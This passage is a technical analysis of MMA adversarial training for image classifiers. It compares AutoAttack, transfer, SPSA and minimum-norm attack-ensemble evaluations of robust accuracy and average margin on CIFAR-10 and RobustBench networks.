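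Part of the difference between the norms therefore does not come from MMA training. At an L2 epsilon of 0.5, even a plain gradient attack succeeds on nearly every image that AutoAttack does. An L-infinity epsilon of 8/255 allows perturbations more than three times as long in L2, so the loss can deviate further from its linear approximation at the image. But the same is true for the fixed-epsilon networks, and their gaps are much smaller.

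The MMA network was less robust to attacks aimed at particular classes. It still classified 50.3% of the images correctly under untargeted APGD with the DLR loss, even with five restarts, but only 41.7% under the targeted version. Targeting also lowered its accuracy under FAB from 47.2% to 42.5%.

Suppose the true class's score is 2 higher than class A's and 3 higher than class B's. Each 1/255 of perturbation towards A shrinks the gap with A by 0.2, and each 1/255 towards B shrinks the gap with B by 0.5. The boundary with A is then 10/255 away and the boundary with B is 6/255 away. With a budget of 8/255, an untargeted attack on the highest wrong score moves towards A and fails, while an attack targeting B succeeds.

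The scale of the scores is probably not the cause. Croce and colleagues found that the MMA network was overconfident, while most of the other L-infinity networks were underconfident, and overconfidence can weaken the cross-entropy gradient. But the untargeted DLR loss, which does not have this problem, did no better than cross-entropy.

The MMA network also shows a faint sign of misleading gradients. PGD with a fixed step of twice epsilon moves almost at random, and on Mądry and colleagues' network it was a weaker attack than PGD with a step of a tenth of epsilon, leaving 46.5% of the images correctly classified compared with 44.9%. On the MMA network, the larger step was slightly stronger, leaving 50.2% compared with 50.6%. Croce and Hein saw larger differences of this kind on defences that had made the loss unsuitable for gradient attacks.

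My best guess is that MMA's training attack had to search too far from the inputs. The L-infinity network had a d_max of four times the test epsilon, and the attack had only ten untargeted PGD steps to find boundary points that far away. If it kept finding the boundary with a class other than the nearest one, training would have moved that boundary and neglected closer ones. The L2 network's d_max was only twice the test epsilon. Running AutoAttack on the networks with other values of d_max would test this, but Croce and Hein included only one MMA network per norm on CIFAR-10.

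### The warning from transfer attacks

Ding and colleagues had evidence of this problem before AutoAttack existed. OMMA-32, the version without the added clean loss, had 53.70% robust accuracy at 8/255 under PGD on its own gradients. Adding adversarial examples made on other networks reduced this to 46.31%. For MMA-32 at 32/255, the same addition reduced robust accuracy from 9.07% to 0.81%, so about nine in ten of the images that had withstood PGD did not withstand the added examples.

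Gaps this large are a sign of gradient masking, which Hitaj and colleagues found in GAIRAT. To check for it, Ding and colleagues ran SPSA, an attack that doesn't use the network's gradients, on all their L-infinity MMA networks. SPSA never fooled a network on an image where PGD had failed, but they tried only the first 100 test images.

The main weakness of the SPSA test is the attack itself, not the small sample. At 8/255, 8.7% of all test images survive APGD-CE but fall to another part of AutoAttack, so a sample of 100 should contain about nine of them. The chance of it containing none is roughly one in ten thousand. SPSA was therefore most likely run on such images and failed to fool the network. Square Attack, which also works without gradients, left 55.5% of the images correctly classified on this network, 14 points more than the full ensemble. A gradient-free attack's failure to find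 new adversarial examples is therefore weak evidence that a network is robust.

### Network size, extra data and training settings

The top entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for L-infinity, a Wide ResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million generated images, has 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy. Judging by depth and width, it has about sixty times as many weights as the MMA network, so the 32-point gap in their robust accuracy is weak evidence about either training rule. The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024.

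Xu and colleagues' experiments better isolate the effect of network size. Their MMA network, a Wide ResNet-28-10 with about six times as many weights as Ding and colleagues' network, reached 44.0% under AutoAttack at 8/255, only 2.6 points above the smaller network. Fixed-epsilon training on the same architecture reached 53.2%. This suggests that size explains a small part of MMA training's deficit and leaves about nine points unexplained.

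Training settings could account for some of those nine points. Fixed-epsilon networks also differ from each other. Mądry and colleagues' Wide ResNet-34-10 has 44.0%, while Engstrom and colleagues' ResNet-50, a smaller network, has 49.3%. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* warns that people may blame a method for a poor result caused by its settings. It lists a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and no early stopping for MMA training, while Rice and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁴ and stopped early. Until someone retrains an MMA network with Rice and colleagues' settings, the nine points are an upper estimate of how much the training rule lowers robust accuracy.

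Extra data can make up for a small network. A ResNet-18 trained with 100 million generated images has 58.5% robust accuracy on RobustBench, more than any L-infinity network in the table above. Extra data can also hide differences between methods. GAIRAT and another method with the same architecture both used extra data, and their robust accuracies on RobustBench are almost the same, at 59.6% and 59.5%.

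Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's helper examples allow a cleaner comparison, because the leaderboard has another entry with the same architecture and number of generated images. With a ResNet-18 and one million images, their method reaches 86.9% clean and 57.1% robust accuracy, compared with 83.5% and 56.7% for the other entry. With a Wide ResNet-28-10, the gains are only 0.8 points in clean accuracy and 0.2 in robust accuracy. These results support their claim that cutting excessive margins improves clean accuracy without lowering robustness, at least for the smaller network.

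High clean accuracy was one of the main attractions of MMA training, but larger networks trained on more data now achieve it without adapting epsilon. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that the newest robust networks have come closer to ordinary ones in clean accuracy, although the gap remains substantial, especially on harder data sets such as CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench's one ordinary network has 94.8% clean accuracy, 1.1 points more than the top robust entry and 10.4 points more than the MMA network.

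### Methods that adapt epsilon

Apart from Fakorede and colleagues' formula, few of the methods that choose a perturbation size for each image have AutoAttack scores. FAT, which stops PGD soon after the first misclassification, has 84.5% clean and 53.5% robust accuracy on RobustBench. TRADES has 84.9% and 53.1% with the same Wide ResNet-34-10 and no extra data. Stopping the attack early therefore seems to cost no robustness, but there's no sign of a real gain either. (The FAT entry's clean accuracy is lower than that of the Wide ResNets described earlier, so it must be a different version of the method.)

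Neither IAAT nor CAT is on the leaderboard. CAT's absence is particularly unfortunate because its robust accuracy depended heavily on the attack's loss.

One of the best results without extra data comes from *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, which uses the same epsilon for every image and raises it to 16/255 late in training. Its Wide ResNet-34-10 has 85.3% clean and 58.0% robust accuracy, and no other network with that architecture on the leaderboard does better without extra or generated images. The method's other components may also contribute to this result.

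### What a ranking at one epsilon leaves out

MMA training is meant to increase the average margin. Robust accuracy at 8/255 doesn't measure this, so a low rank on that metric doesn't by itself show that the method failed. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that Ding and colleagues wanted robustness adapted to each input rather than to a single radius.

Xu and colleagues' AutoAttack results at five perturbation sizes can be used to check whether testing at a single epsilon understated MMA training's robustness. Joining their points with straight lines and taking the area under each curve from 0 to 16/255 gives the average margin, with any margin above 16/255 counted as 16/255. MMA training was designed to increase something close to this quantity, but it has the lowest value, 7.3/255, compared with 8.3/255 for training at a fixed epsilon of 8/255 and 8.6/255 for TRADES.

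The ranking also reverses at 16/255. In Ding and colleagues' tests, MMA-32 led training with a fixed epsilon of 8/255 by almost seven points, but under AutoAttack, Xu and colleagues' MMA network trailed by about two. The two comparisons used different networks and settings, so the stronger attack may not be the only reason. Still, the original lead at large L-infinity perturbations now looks doubtful.

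The L2 curves are more reliable. At a radius of 0.5, AutoAttack's results were within 0.1 points of the original test's for both the MMA and DDN networks. For MMA-1.0, the average margin found by the Carlini–Wagner attack was also nearly equal to the area under the network's curve. PGD might still miss more adversarial examples at 2.0 or 2.5, where nobody has published AutoAttack results for these networks.

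### Attack ensembles that measure the whole curve

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues proposed replacing the single epsilon with the whole robustness curve. They collected seven minimum-norm attacks, including DDN and a new minimum-norm version of APGD. For each image, they kept the shortest perturbation that any of the attacks found.

Running every attack with every restart and target would take too long, so Scionis and colleagues build smaller ensembles step by step. At each step, they give more computation to the attack that most reduces the gap between the measured curves and the best available ones per forward or backward pass added. The ensembles use at most 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. The researchers chose them using 17 networks and tested them on 13 others.

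At 12,000 passes, the ensembles estimated the whole curve at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 test networks in L2 and 10 of 13 in L-infinity. At the benchmark's own epsilon, they lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack in L2 and 0.2 points less in L-infinity. DDN was available for the L2 ensembles, but the procedure never selected it.

Scionis and colleagues rank networks by average margin, which is the area under each network's curve. They express it as a percentage of the average margin one would get by picking, for each image, the tested network with the largest margin.

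Rankings based on a single epsilon were unstable. On CIFAR-10 in L2, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places as epsilon varied, and on ImageNet in L-infinity, all ten moved by at least two. But in L-infinity only one pair of networks reversed order beyond the benchmark's epsilon, so the usual ranking may be a better guide to larger perturbations in that norm than this instability suggests.

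They didn't test any MMA-trained or DDN-trained network, even though their score measures what MMA training tries to maximise. The network they list only as "Xu" is almost certainly the DyART network trained with generated data. It had 64.8% robust accuracy at 8/255 on their 1,000 images, and RobustBench lists DyART at 63.9% on the full test set. The "Xu" network ranked fourth of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 and fifth over the whole L-infinity curve, but only eleventh in L2.

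A ResNet-18 that Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained in L2 came first in that norm, with a score of 82%. It therefore had the largest average L2 margin of the 20 networks, even though their method is meant to remove excessive margins. Only a few were trained in L2, so it had little competition.

These ensembles might overestimate the robustness of an MMA network in L-infinity. The versions with 4,000 and 8,000 passes contain no targeted attacks in that norm, and the largest uses only 100 of its passes for a targeted attack. Those choices suited the 17 networks used to build the ensembles, but on Ding and colleagues' network, targeted attacks lowered robust accuracy from about 50% to below 42%.
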